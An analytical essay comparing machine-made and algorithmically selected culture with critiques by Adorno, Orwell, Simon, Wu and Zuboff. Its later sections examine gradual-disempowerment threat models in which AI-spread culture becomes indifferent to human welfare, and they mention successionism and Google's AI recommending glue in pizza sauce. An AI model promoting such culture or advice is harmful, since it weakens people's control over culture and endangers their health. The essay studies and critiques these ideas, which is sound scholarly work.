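# Machine production versus algorithmic selection of culture: what AI adds to older critiques

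## What is being asked: who makes culture, who selects it and who steers it

Critics have argued since the 1940s that commercial firms shape culture by deciding what the public gets to hear, read and watch. The philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno used the term *culture industry* for the commercial system that supplies standardised culture to mass audiences. Later critics of the *attention economy* argued that firms compete for scarce human attention and shape media to capture it. In both accounts, human writers, musicians, actors and editors made the material, working for the firms or through them. AI systems can now generate songs, texts, images and conversations themselves. The question is whether this change supports predictions about humans losing influence over culture that the older critics could not have made, or only strengthens effects they had already described.

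A listener in 2026 may hear a song that one AI system made, in a sequence that another chose, in an app whose owner mainly wants the subscription renewed. If the listener's taste drifts over the years, the drift alone won't show which of these caused it, because several changes have come at once. Finding the cause requires examining making, selecting and steering separately.

### From maker to listener

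A song passes through four stages. *Production* is making the song, and in "machine production" an AI system makes it. *Selection*, also called curation, is deciding which existing items reach which people, whether an editor or an algorithm decides. *Transmission* is passing the song, or something in it, from one person to another, as when a friend sends a link or a student copies the chord changes. *Consumption* is listening to it. The stages form a loop because listeners may go on to write songs of their own. UNESCO's 2025 framework for cultural statistics uses a similar division into creation and production, dissemination and consumption, and preservation and transmission. It has no separate stage for selection, which is needed here to compare editors with algorithms.

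Recommender systems work at the selection stage, ranking existing items for each user, usually by predicted engagement, or how likely the user is to click, watch or keep listening. *Playlists and the Datafication of Music Formatting* (Prey, 2021) describes three methods that the streaming service Spotify has combined. Collaborative filtering groups users who have played the same songs and offers one of them what another has played. Language-processing software scans blogs and reviews to find which artists people write about together, and in what words. For a track that nobody has played yet, a neural network compares the raw audio with that of other tracks. Most of the data about listeners comes from behaviour, such as plays and skips, rather than from stated opinions. In a 2025 interview with the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, the music journalist Liz Pelly said that the software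 predicts which songs a person will not skip, which are not necessarily the songs that person likes.

A recommender can bury a song or make it famous, and although it cannot write one, it can change what people write. Lo-fi hip-hop began in the early 2010s with amateur producers trading rough, sample-based beats on SoundCloud and internet forums. Then streaming playlists became the main way to hear the genre. Listeners came to expect one particular sound, Pelly told KQED, and musicians had a reason to make the same thing over and over.

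A generative model works at the production stage. It learns patterns from a large body of existing text, sound or images and uses them to make new items. OpenAI's image model DALL·E, for example, drew an armchair in the shape of an avocado when asked for one. The same technology can also be used at other stages, as when a chatbot explains a song to a student or suggests ten others. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe AI as "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture". Producing culture and selecting it remain distinct jobs even when one company or program does both.

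### One playlist, four arrangements

People listening to a playlist of quiet instrumental music for studying, for example, barely pay attention to it. Spotify's research in 2012 found many users who wanted to press play and leave the music running. Pelly reported in a *Harper's* article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *‘Ghosts’ of Spotify*, that such listeners often did not know what song or artist they were hearing. They can skip a track that annoys them, but they are unlikely to notice who made it. Anyone who is going to refuse, alter or notice something will therefore mostly have to do so before the music reaches these listeners.

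Suppose first that a person composes each track and a human editor picks it. The composer can turn down the job, change the ending or insist on a credit. The editor can leave the track off the playlist or move it down the list. One editor at the streaming service Deezer said that ordering the tracks took up most of the time spent on a playlist. Editors may also rely on software. Spotify's editors used a tool called PUMA that monitored plays, skips and saves for every track, and Prey concludes that the opposition between man and machine does not hold in practice.

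Editors' reluctance did not stop Spotify's Perfect Fit Content programme, which the company presented to them in 2017. Production companies commissioned musicians to record cheap background music, the tracks appeared under invented names and biographies, and Spotify paid lower royalties on them. Senior staff encouraged editors to add these tracks to playlists. Most editors disliked the arrangement, according to Pelly's account to KQED, and Spotify eventually hired a new team to run the playlists in question. By 2023, hundreds of playlists drew more than 90% of their tracks from the programme. The editors' reluctance did oblige the company to find other people, and former employees and musicians could later describe to a journalist what they had seen. Most of the musicians Pelly spoke with, however, had submitted their recordings, taken the fee and knew nothing of what happened next.

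In the next case, a human still composes the music but an algorithm replaces the editor. Spotify's "algo-torial" playlists are a halfway version, in which editors assemble a large pool of songs and software picks from it for each listener. Other playlists are entirely algorithmic. The composer can still refuse or revise, but the engineers and managers who decide what the software should maximise now control selection, and they can change the rule without hearing the music. Nobody has to listen to a playlist before it goes out, and because each subscriber gets a different one, outsiders cannot easily see what the software leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes the result as "hidden constraints on cultural possibility". The phrase fits, though editors rarely made their rejections public either.

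When a machine makes the music and a human editor selects it, the losses are different. Somebody types a request, or a company runs a generator overnight, and no musician can decline the commission or object to the brief. The person making the request can discard the result, and the model's developer can block certain requests. The editor can still listen and say no, provided they know what the track is. If the uploader doesn't disclose that, the editor has to guess. Carman (2026) reports in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI* that listeners have complained to Spotify about artist profiles that seemed human until the persona turned out to be AI-generated, and that the company now asks artists to disclose which they are.

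In the last case, a machine makes the track and an algorithm places it, so no one may hear the music until it reaches a student who is thinking about something else. People can still refuse such music, but they do it by category. In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles that appear to show AI-generated people, and said that it would leave those profiles out of both editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default. Houghton (2026) reported in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* that by October the company had kept 50 million tracks out of recommendations, on top of 75 million that it had deleted earlier in the year. No team of editors could refuse tracks on that scale, but the method is coarse. The badge depends on the artist's public identity and not on how the music was made, so it does not apply to a real person who uploads wholly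 generated tracks under a real name and photograph. Spotify also controls the rule, and it once favoured cheap anonymous recordings on these same playlists. It could let machine-made music back in by changing the rule again.

People arguing about AI and culture often fail to distinguish between replacing the editor, who listens to music before the public does, and replacing the composer, whose consent the company needed to have any music at all.

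### Culture as competing variants

To describe culture as a whole, much of the recent literature borrows from evolutionary theory. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that people acquire from others through social transmission and that can affect their behaviour. A *cultural variant* is a piece of culture, such as an idea, practice, style or belief, that people can copy and that can compete with others. Culture evolves because there are different variants (variation), people pass them on (transmission), and some become more common than others because more people adopt them (selection). Selection in this sense is wider than curation, such as an editor dropping a song, because it also includes songs dying out when nobody hums them.

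In earlier upheavals, gunpowder from China gave Europe a new variant, the printing press changed transmission, and the Renaissance taste for classical art changed which variants people adopted. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that intelligent machines affect variation, transmission and selection at once. They write that recommender systems "do not add variation in cultural traits", though these systems alter which traits people keep and pass on. Generative models do add variation, mostly by recombining what people have already made.

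Their clearest example of a machine adding something of its own to culture comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. It had learned from human games and then from playing against itself, and it calculated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its 37th move in the second game. The quality of professional players' decisions had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, but it rose abruptly after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also began to find moves that resembled neither the old human repertoire nor the machine's. A *machine-originated trait*, meaning a word, style, move or idea that enters human culture from an AI system's output, had spread because players wanted to win, without needing a recommender system to promote it. Go favours this kind of spread, however, because winning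 and losing show players which moves are good, and there is no comparable test for a melody. Brinkmann and colleagues also distinguish AlphaGo from language models, which mainly learn to reproduce what humans have written.

The framework is better at classifying effects than at predicting them. It describes selection in several directions: machines select what people learn, people select among machines (by training them on human feedback, or by buying one and not another), and people may prefer a human maker to a machine or the reverse. Its "tentative conjectures" leave open whether creative machines will help people take part in creative work or crowd them out.

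Treating culture as a collection of separate items poses a further difficulty. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) uses the example of ripped jeans, which have signalled poverty, punk rebellion or casual trendiness depending on the cultural associations around them. On this view, traits get their meaning from one another, and a change in one can shift many. Cultural attraction theory, another school, holds that people rebuild what they hear into familiar shapes, so transformation matters more than selection. The idea of variants can still be useful, but a count of how many songs machines made last year will not by itself show how much machines changed music.

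### What it would mean to lose influence

*Cultural disempowerment* is the loss of humans' ability to steer how culture develops, even if they still enjoy it. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Its argument starts from culture's *dependence on human carriers*, meaning that until now only people could make culture and pass it on. The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss.

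In relative disempowerment, human culture may flourish as never before and still move to the margins. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, where many Indigenous artists have better tools and wider distribution than their ancestors did but live in states dominated by another culture. Machines would make most entertainment and educational material, still for human audiences, while human creators would work in niches or direct AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues say this is not obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be far less able to correct course. In absolute disempowerment, people become irrelevant to the making of culture and stop benefiting from it. Culture might change too fast for anyone to follow, or become actively harmful, with ideologies that no longer need living human supporters to persist.

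In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) adds the condition that people can no longer recognise what has happened, because culture shapes the preferences by which they would judge it. This may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test. If complaints count as evidence of disempowerment and silence counts as evidence of a deeper form of it, no survey result could count as evidence against the claim.

Sahoo does propose a measurement, a Cultural Human Influence Index for each country or other jurisdiction, which is a weighted sum of four scores:

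C-HII = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The weights add up to 1. The production score is the share of widely consumed items, weighted by attention, that humans primarily created. The selection score is the share of curation decisions that humans make. Participation measures how much people interact with other people rather than with AI systems, and diversity compares the range of AI output with that of human work. Scoring production and selection separately improves on a general worry about "AI and culture", but adding the scores together loses some of the distinction. With equal weights, a playlist of human music chosen by an algorithm gets the same total on the first two scores as a playlist of machine music chosen by an editor. Weighting production by attention also mixes the two stages, because the production score should rise when Spotify stops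 recommending machine-made songs, even if musicians make no more music than before.

### When a prediction counts as new

A prediction about AI and culture is new if it follows from machine production, would not follow from human production under the same owners and selection, and does not appear in any older text.

Background playlists show how the conditions work. Suppose someone predicts that streaming services will fill these playlists with cheap, anonymous tracks at the expense of named artists. However many AI tracks now occupy those slots, the prediction fails because it doesn't depend on machine production. Spotify already did this with human musicians through Perfect Fit Content, which is a useful control because the owner, the listeners and the commercial motive were all in place and people still made the music. Now suppose the prediction is that background music will continue with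 no musician left who could turn down the work or talk to a reporter afterwards. This does depend on machine production, and whether it is new depends on what earlier writers wrote.

Predictions fall into three grades of novelty. Some were *stated before*, as claims about the culture of the writer's own time. Others were *stated before only as a conditional*: a writer said what would happen if machines could compose or converse, at a time when they could not. The reasoning is then old and only the fulfilment of the condition is new, though that may matter a great deal in practice. A prediction was *not available before* when older texts contain neither the claim nor the conditional, typically because it needs a premise that earlier writers lacked or would have denied. This last grade is always provisional, since one overlooked essay or novel can overturn it. The grades do not measure whether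 a prediction is true.

A prediction that rests only on volume is the hard case. A company could in principle pay musicians to record 50 million throwaway tracks, but none would. Such a prediction therefore meets the second condition only because of price, and it is a weaker candidate for novelty than one that rests on the absence of a human maker.

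## What the older critiques assumed about human makers

Most of the older critics took for granted the people who composed the songs and wrote the books. Adorno didn't, and he thought these composers and writers were useful to the companies for reasons that had little to do with their talent.

### The hit song as handicraft

In *On Popular Music* (1941), Adorno tried to explain why American hit songs sounded so alike. He used the word *standardisation* to mean that a ready-made scheme governs a song before anyone starts writing it. The chorus has thirty-two bars, the melody stays within an octave and one note, and each part begins and ends on the expected harmony whatever happens in between. The subjects also came in fixed types, such as songs about mother or laments for a lost girl. A songwriter could replace the opening of one chorus with the opening of another without harming the song.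 In Beethoven, by contrast, Adorno argued that a detail gets its meaning from the whole piece and means little outside it. He thought standardised music could still be complex, and considered stock jazz arrangements more complicated rhythmically than early Viennese classical music.

Adorno thought popular music was industrial "only in its promotion and distribution", while writing a hit "still remains in a handicraft stage". Cars and breakfast foods are alike because factories make them, but this did not explain why songs were alike. The composer, the harmoniser and the arranger divided the work among themselves, but he thought they were copying the look of industry. The standard patterns did not save money either, since a song that broke them would have cost no more to write.

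He therefore looked for another cause and found it in imitation. One song succeeded, hundreds of others copied it, and the most successful features became rules. Large companies then took over the rules and refused to promote songs that broke them. They also relied on *plugging*, repeating a song until the public accepted it, because listeners could not otherwise tell one hit from another. Nearly all of this happens at the selection stage. Composers matter to the explanation because they respond to what the companies promote, much as lo-fi producers later responded to streaming playlists. Anything else that copied past hits could replace them in the explanation.

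### Why business wanted the craftsman

Adorno thought the handicraft of songwriting suited big business very well, and he did not treat it as a leftover that industry would soon eliminate. A few companies controlled popular music, and he believed the public would resist if it saw this clearly. Music was also a luxury, and people still saw their choice of luxuries as a matter of personal taste. The companies therefore had to hide the standardisation, and it helped that an individual really had written each song. The public needed the illusion of individual achievement and "to a certain extent, even the reality".

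Adorno predicted that if the handicraft disappeared altogether, "a synthetic means of hiding standardization would have to be evolved". He added that its "elements are even now in existence."

Adorno used the term *pseudo-individualisation* for surface variety that hides standardised products. His main example was jazz improvisation. Musicians really did improvise, he said, but the framework left them so few options that their departures from it had become standard too. He thought the labels given to styles and bands also hid this sameness. Fans had to prefer swing to sweet, or Benny Goodman to Guy Lombardo, as if ticking boxes on a questionnaire, when the material underneath was much the same. Audiences also credited band leaders with what arrangers had written. Adorno considered the arrangers probably the most competent musicians in the United States, and thought they stayed obscure partly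 because a visible arranger would have spoiled the impression of spontaneity.

The prediction is only that companies without craftsmen will need some other way to make their products seem individual. It leaves open whether people will have less say over music than before. It also depends on the machine's songs being as standardised as the old ones. If the machine produced real variety, a company would have no sameness to hide, though it might still want to hide that a machine made the songs.

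A fake biography on a machine-made track is weak evidence for Adorno's conditional, because companies were already writing fake biographies for music made by people. Spotify's Perfect Fit Content programme put made-up names and biographies on recordings by human musicians, so a company may invent artists well before it stops using human musicians. That fits Adorno's remark that the elements already existed.

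### Performers who fit in

Three years later the making of culture looked more industrial. *The Culture Industry*, a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (Adorno and Horkheimer, 1944), described films, radio and magazines as one system. It called the production of cheap biographies, pseudo-documentary novels and hit songs "factory-like", though only "more or less". Specialists calculated the gags and the office shared them out. This is hard to reconcile with the 1941 description of songwriting as handicraft, and the chapter does not resolve the difference. But people still worked in the factory, and much of the chapter is about how the industry managed them.

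Adorno and Horkheimer argued that the culture industry controlled makers mostly by shutting out those who did not fit. Film companies distrusted manuscripts that were not backed by a bestseller. Performers "belong to the industry long before it displays them", because those who hoped for work had already learned to fit in. Someone with a distinctive manner could still succeed once the industry recognised it and could sell it. On their account, the industry forgave Orson Welles for breaking the rules because his exceptions seemed calculated and so confirmed the rules. They drew on Tocqueville to describe what happened to those who would not adapt. Nobody threatens the dissenter's life or property, but the dissenter becomes a stranger, powerless economically and then in spirit.

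This form of control works only on people who could lose their livelihood. A generative model has none, so a company that wants a different song from it doesn't need this kind of threat.

Adorno and Horkheimer thought commercial pressure left human makers little freedom. They described "artistic experts" who quarrelled with sponsors and censors over how far a lie could stretch before it became unbelievable, but they attributed these quarrels mainly to competing interests. In their view, the work had taken its marketable form before the quarrels began. They did allow that a specialist's professional reputation sometimes preserved "a last remnant of objective independence". Their account gives little support to anyone defending commercial songwriting against machines as a free human art, since they thought it had stopped being free by 1944. At most, it supports a claim about losing the little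 independence that remained.

The chapter also casts doubt on the 1941 argument's prediction about disguise, which assumes an audience that would object if it knew. Adorno and Horkheimer open the 1944 chapter by claiming that the people at the top were no longer much interested in concealing their monopoly, and that films and radio no longer had to pretend to be art. They close it by describing consumers who buy the products "even though they see through them". If they are right, a company that got rid of its composers might not bother with a synthetic disguise.

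Adorno returned to the subject in 1963 in *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, where he warned readers not to take the word "industry" too literally. It referred to the standardised product and to efficient distribution, "but not strictly to the production process". Film came closest to a factory, with its machines, its extensive division of labour and its workers who did not own the equipment, but even there "individual forms of production are nevertheless maintained". He compared the culture industry to an office, which can adopt industrial organisation without manufacturing anything. He also wrote of a "perennial conflict" in film between the artists and those who control the industry, a stronger description than the squabbles of 1944.

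The same essay has a version of the earlier conditional that is a matter of degree. Adorno wrote that the more dehumanised the industry's methods and content become, the more diligently it promotes great personalities and heart-throbs. This version applies even while human songwriters remain. Taken to its limit, it predicts that a company with no human makers would promote personalities hardest of all. Adorno also offered a kind of answer to the problem of the knowing audience. He argued that people want the deception even when they see through it, so long as it brings some brief gratification, which means a disguise can be worth having even if it fools nobody.

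It is unclear how well any of this describes real listeners. Adorno conceded that research had not conclusively proved that particular products of the culture industry made their audiences regress, but he thought it safe to assume that "steady drops hollow the stone". His texts provide little evidence that an idea about human makers is true, even when they show that it is old.

### Orwell's writing machines

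George Orwell did imagine culture without human makers, and his reasons were political. *The Prevention of Literature*, which Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2018) republished in an e-book of his essays, argues that prose literature cannot survive under totalitarian rule. Tearle's *A Summary and Analysis of George Orwell’s ‘The Prevention of Literature’* (2021) dates the essay's publication in the magazine *Polemic* to January 1946.

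Orwell argues that an imaginative writer records experience and cannot convincingly claim to like what he dislikes. Totalitarian doctrine, however, changes without notice. An English Communist who had spent twenty months believing that Germany had been wronged more than it had done wrong had to believe the reverse after the eight o'clock news on 22 June 1941. A politician can make that switch, but a writer who tries has to lie about his feelings or suppress them, and he runs out of ideas. Such a state might still want its citizens to have something to read, so Orwell asked how it would produce it.

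In 1946 Orwell wrote that "it would probably not be beyond human ingenuity to write books by machinery", and then gave examples of people who already worked like machines. Teams of artists at Disney subordinated their own styles to what was essentially a factory process. Tired hacks wrote radio features to order, and producers and censors chopped them into shape. Literary schools advertised ready-made plots at a few shillings each, or an "algebraical formula" for plots, or packs of cards marked with characters and situations that the buyer could shuffle and deal into a story. Orwell thought a totalitarian state would probably use some such method, with bureaucrats planning each book and so many people working on it that it would be no more individual than a Ford car. His essay has people at every stage, although *Orwell on AI* describes the result as an automaton that needs no human intervention.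 He warned that such a state would remove imagination and, as far as possible, even consciousness from writing, and he took it for granted that the results would be rubbish.

Three years later, Orwell put the automaton in his novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A machine called the versificator composes sentimental songs for the proles, the working-class majority, and Julia, the heroine, services one of the machines that write novels. Officials still issue the directives and touch up the results. One of the machine's songs is popular in London for weeks, and a woman hanging out washing sings it so tunefully that the hero finds it almost pleasant. Orwell imagined people passing on a machine-originated trait to one another, 67 years before Go players began to copy AlphaGo.

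Unlike Adorno's companies, which could use the songwriter as cover, Orwell's state also has a motive to replace writers with machines. An honest writer is a danger to it, because any writing "that was not rubbish would endanger the structure of the state". A machine has no experience to falsify, so nobody has to force it to lie. The argument depends on the machine's work being bad. Orwell's whole essay rests on the claim that good prose comes only from a free mind, and a machine that wrote well would break that link between literary quality and liberty.

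Quillette's *Reading Orwell in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a fixation on state power led Orwell astray. This is a fair criticism of his forecast, since the companies that built today's language models sell them to willing customers. But most of Orwell's examples came from commerce, and his essay lists press monopolies and hackwork among the things that wore down English writers. A market version of the idea soon appeared in Roald Dahl's story "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953), in which an engineer builds a machine that writes magazine fiction, and its owners pay established authors to stop writing and lend their names to its work. Those borrowed names are very nearly the synthetic disguise that Adorno had predicted twelve years earlier.

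### Critics who began with the audience

The economist Herbert Simon considered the problem from the reader's side. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes his 1971 essay on organisations in an "information-rich world". Simon compared information to his neighbours' rabbits, which had multiplied from a single pair. Just as more rabbits leave less lettuce, more information leaves its recipients with less attention to spare. He wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", so someone has to decide how to allocate that attention. Simon thought that readers bore most of the cost of information, and suggested that friends include their reading time when working out what *The New York Times* cost them.

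Simon's argument requires a human reader with limited time, but it works whoever wrote the newspaper. He named a machine as a possible source of the trouble, saying that a computer added to an organisation would reduce the information others had to handle only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention*, which quotes the same essay, gives the resulting rule for designers, which is to ask first how much information the system will keep away from people. Simon was thinking of managers and their reports rather than songs, but in 1971 he had already raised in print the worry that machines might add to the excess of information when they should be reducing it.

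In remarks about self-defence, Simon observed that people have always met fast talkers whom they could not refute on the spot, and have coped by waiting until the next day, when they find the hole in the argument. Simon's father taught a rule: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." The rule assumes that the salesman will eventually go home. A program that can talk at any hour and pick up where it left off is harder to wait out.

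In *The Attention Merchants* (2016), the legal scholar Tim Wu traces the history of a business built on scarce attention. Through newspapers, radio, television and the internet, merchants give the public free diversion and sell its attention to advertisers. The first such merchant was Benjamin Day, founder of the New York *Sun*. According to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Tim Wu*, notes on one of Wu's talks, the city's biggest paper had a circulation of only 2,000 in 1830. Day cut the price to a penny, opened with a story about tragic lovers and sold the readers' attention to advertisers.

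The people who supply the diversion change from one period to the next. WPR's *Converting Your Clicks Into Cash*, based on an interview with Wu, lists television channels, clickbait producers and celebrities alongside Facebook and Google. Tom Vanderbilt, reviewing Wu's book, wrote that the public had become "the consumers, the producers, and the content". Since the bargain survived the change from paid reporters to unpaid users, it could presumably survive a change to machines, which would make the diversion even cheaper. The audience can also put pressure on the merchants. The Shorenstein Center's *Tim Wu* (2016) reports on an event that year where Wu discussed how people were fighting back against advertising's encroachment. They could do that whether a person or a machine had made the programme between the advertisements.

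James Williams, a former Google strategist who took up philosophy, was more concerned with what the competition for attention does to a person's will. In *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), he compares information to the bricks in Tetris. One badly placed brick does little harm, but the player loses control when the bricks fall too fast. Williams mainly blames designers who build apps to maximise clicks and time spent, and his argument does not depend on where the information comes from.

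Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) explicitly identifies users as the makers, but the business it describes can do without their writing as long as it can observe their behaviour. Users produce and read a public "first text" of posts, videos and messages. Behind it, the companies compile a "shadow text" of data about users' behaviour, which they use to predict and influence what people will do. What users post is only one source of that data. Someone who posts nothing and watches machine-made videos all evening still reveals when they paused, what they skipped and how long they stayed. Zuboff also describes the companies as radically indifferent to what people post, provided that the data keeps coming.

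### Which claims need a human maker

The table sorts the main claims by what happens to each if a machine replaces the maker and the owners stay the same.

| Claim | What human makers do in it | If machines replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Hits converge on a pattern (Adorno, 1941) | Copy earlier hits so that companies will promote their songs | Survives, if companies still favour songs that resemble past hits |
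| Handicraft hides standardisation (Adorno, 1941) | Give each song a real individual author | Fails, and the prediction of a synthetic disguise takes over |
| Fear of exclusion keeps makers in line (Adorno and Horkheimer, 1944) | Conform in order to keep working | Fails for the machine, though it may still apply to the staff who run it |
| Artists and controllers are in lasting conflict (Adorno, 1963) | Disagree with the people who employ them | Fails where no artist remains |
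| Plentiful information makes attention scarce (Simon, 1971) | Nothing that a machine could not do | Survives, while people are the readers |
| Merchants resell attention (Wu, 2016) | Supply the free diversion | Survives, at lower cost |

The claims about sameness and captured attention depend on an audience and a company that controls what reaches it, and machines can supply the rest. The claims that fail are mostly about makers who might refuse. In Adorno's work, the human maker both disguises the company and opposes it, so a company that replaces its makers loses a disguise and an opponent. Adorno saw in 1941 that the company would have to replace the disguise. He did not conclude in 1963 that it would also be rid of an opponent, though this follows just as directly from the conflict he described that year. Orwell came closer to that conclusion by describing a state that had good reason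 to want its writers gone.

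## The case that machine production is a new kind of threat

Adorno and Orwell thought human makers mattered because they could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point to a more basic limit on culture, one that requires neither courage nor talent. Ideas have lasted only if enough people stayed alive to hold them and pass them on, so a culture that ruined its people tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit weakens if machines can make culture and pass it on, and that culture could then become worse for people than was possible before.

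### How human carriers limited the harm

On this account, some cultural variants spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes, craft skills and currency do. Others spread like parasites, by coercion or by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues compare this process to natural selection. Neither is directed at the welfare of humans or animals, but natural selection often produces healthy animals because starving or injured ones are less likely to breed.

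To survive, a harmful practice therefore had to appeal to individuals, if only by playing on their biases, without weakening their community so badly that it lost out to its rivals. The second condition limited harm only loosely. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to murder, suicide and genocide, and an ideology whose victims belong to another group may easily meet that condition. People also steer culture on purpose, by teaching, criticising, moderating and choosing what to make, which protects them without a community having to collapse first.

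Competition between groups protects people only if the groups are fairly separate. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulated a population in which each person learns a skill from the best available teacher. If the teacher's skill is z, the learner's skill is a random draw:

z′ ~ Gumbel(z − α, β)

The Gumbel distribution describes the best of several attempts. Here z is the teacher's skill, α is how far learners typically fall short of it, and β is how widely their results vary. In a group of 1,000, the best new learner reaches about z − α + 7.5β on average, and the next generation copies that person. The group progresses because a few learners land far above the average.

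Zhong and colleagues compare two ways of using AI. "Substitute" users let AI produce most of the work, while "complement" users take its suggestions but do the work themselves. In one comparison, substitution halved both α and β, which halved the group's gain in each generation. Complement use cut α by 20% and β by 5%. The substitute users led at first, but the complement users overtook them after 18 generations.

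Substitution still benefits each individual more in the short run, so it becomes dominant in a single mixed population. Dividing people into groups can reverse the result, because the groups that keep their variety eventually do better and the others copy them. Over repeated runs, however, this happened only when more than about 90% of encounters were within a person's own group. Zhong and colleagues note that the underlying model has little direct empirical support, and it concerns skills rather than deadly ideologies. But it suggests that a well-connected world has already lost some of the protection Kulveit and colleagues describe. Print, broadcasting and the internet connected people before machines wrote anything, so machine production did not cause that part of the loss.

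### If machines can take every role

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in all its cultural roles, including that of the audience. The printing press changed how culture spread, the video camera changed how people made it, and web analytics changed how companies tracked it, but all three still depended on people.

They expect people to adopt machine-made culture willingly. Few people have friends with unlimited patience and affection, and an AI companion can supply both. Machine-made stories and pictures are cheap and can be tailored to each person, even when better ones exist. As more of culture passes through AI systems, people who avoid them give up more, and some parts of culture may become as hard to take part in without an AI as a court case is without a lawyer. Meanwhile, people need time to learn the new dangers,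 as they did with spam and online radicalisation.

Not everyone accepts the premise. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued in 2025 that large models resemble markets, bureaucracies and the printing press more than they resemble intelligent agents. Such models summarise and reorganise what people have made, and lose some of it in the process. If that is all they do, people still carry culture and limit it as before. The comparison with markets and bureaucracies is less comforting than the one with print, since Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and states have served people largely because they needed people's work. *Cognition spaces* (2026) comes closer to the view of Kulveit and colleagues, describing the cultural forms that language models now help to shape as "no longer tightly aligned with human interests".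 It presents this as a theoretical possibility and does not measure it.

From this premise, Kulveit and colleagues predict that culture will come to favour whatever AI systems easily understand and copy, or whatever benefits those systems. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that other companies' models could readily reproduce. They also expect culture to change faster, and consider this dangerous "even if selection pressures remained human-centric". Machines could search for whatever holds people's attention, or for the most persuasive conspiracy theory, faster than societies could learn to resist it. The paper also predicts that ideologies could survive even if they harmed the people who hold them, and that human makers would move to the margins and might increasingly make things to suit an AI audience.

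Recommender systems can bring about some of this without generating anything.

| Prediction | What machine selection can do alone | What needs machine production |
|---|---|---|
| Culture favours what machines handle easily | Reward makers who suit the ranking software | Favour patterns that models reproduce easily and later models learn from |
| Culture changes faster | Test and promote existing items quickly | Keep supplying new items to test |
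| Ideologies outlast the people they harm | Very little, since people must still write and repeat the material | Restate and develop an ideology with no believers left |
| Human makers move to the margins | Favour some makers over others | Replace makers as a group |

The prediction about ideologies depends most on machine production, but it also requires machines to take over transmission. A machine-written text that ruined its reader and was never passed on would do its damage only once. Ideologies can become more harmful over time only if versions of them keep spreading and changing, and people's survival stops mattering to that spread only if it happens mainly between machines.

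### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Jan Kulveit returned to this limit in a 2026 post, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, using Black Forest cake as one example. Recipes for the cake compete, and those that taste better or photograph well may spread further. But no cake recipe is millions of words long, uses the notation of quantum field theory, or kills the cook. People rarely notice these limits because every recipe so far has had to pass through human memory and human kitchens. As a harmless example of a recipe not bound by these limits, Kulveit cites pizza with glue in the sauce, which Google's AI recommended in 2024 based on an old Reddit joke.

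The serious example comes from southern Africa, where a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision in 1856 that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British. An epidemic was already killing the herds, which made the prophecy easier to believe. By Kulveit's figures, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved to death. The survivors had to ask the colonists for help. Nobody believes the prophecy now because, according to Kulveit, it destroyed the community that believed it.

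Kulveit compares culture that spreads mainly between AI systems to a virus that lives mainly in one species and occasionally infects another. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly usually has little chance to infect others, which limits how deadly it can become. That limit doesn't protect the second species, because the virus can kill every member it reaches and still spread through the first. People would be the second species. Kulveit thinks the more plausible danger is ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on having machines spread those same ideas, rather than beliefs that make people destroy themselves outright.

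The history fits the argument less well than Kulveit suggests. The Xhosa outlived the belief and, as a commenter on the post pointed out, now number more than nine million and are South Africa's second-largest ethnic group. Another commenter attributed the belief's disappearance to the prophecy's false predictions. This seems the better explanation, since the survivors could see that no ancestors had come. If so, part of the old protection is people's ability to compare what they were told with what happened, and machine production doesn't remove that ability by itself. That ability offers less protection against a belief with no deadline and no visible harm. A third commenter gave the example of successionism, the view that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs.

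Another objection is that the argument also implies something false. Most of the world's ideas can spread without Xhosa people, so by the same reasoning nothing selects for ideas that keep the Xhosa alive, and world culture should have evolved to be as bad for them as possible, which it evidently hasn't. One reply is that the reasoning predicts only indifference, because killing people who aren't needed to spread an idea doesn't help it spread.

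This answer makes the argument valid but weakens its conclusion. Indifference is enough to remove the limit on how much harm culture can do, but it gives no reason to expect culture to do as much harm as the old limit allowed, let alone more. Indifference can still kill, as when a builder drains a pond without thinking of the frogs, but the builder needs a reason to drain it. Kulveit's more plausible danger does include such a reason, because people have money, computing power and votes that could help an idea spread. But an idea that depends on human donations needs donors, and a version that bankrupts them will lose ground to one that leaves them able to give again. Part of the old limit therefore returns as long as people have resources that can help ideas spread, or as long as they build and repair the machines.

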